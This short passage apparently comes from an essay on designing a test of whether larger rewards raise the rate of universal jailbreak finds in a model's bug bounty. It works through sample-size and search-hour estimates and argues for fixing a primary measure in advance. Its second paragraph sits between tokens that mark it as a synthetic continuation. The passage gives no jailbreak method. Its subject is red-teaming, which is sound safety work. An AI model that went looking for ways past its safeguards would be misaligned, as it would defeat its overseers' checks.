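A test that counted only universal jailbreaks would produce far too few finds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of finds, an organiser needs about 68 finds across two equal groups. At the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the lower-paid group alone would have to search for about 84,000 hours. Detecting a 37% rise, like the one Google saw after its 2024 increase, would take about 320 finds. Both totals are too low because finds are not independent, since a few people make most of them.

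The organiser could get an answer sooner by measuring how many hours each person works and how many of the questions they get the model to answer. It should choose one of these as the main result before the test begins. Otherwise, it could easily pick whichever one happened to favour the higher reward.
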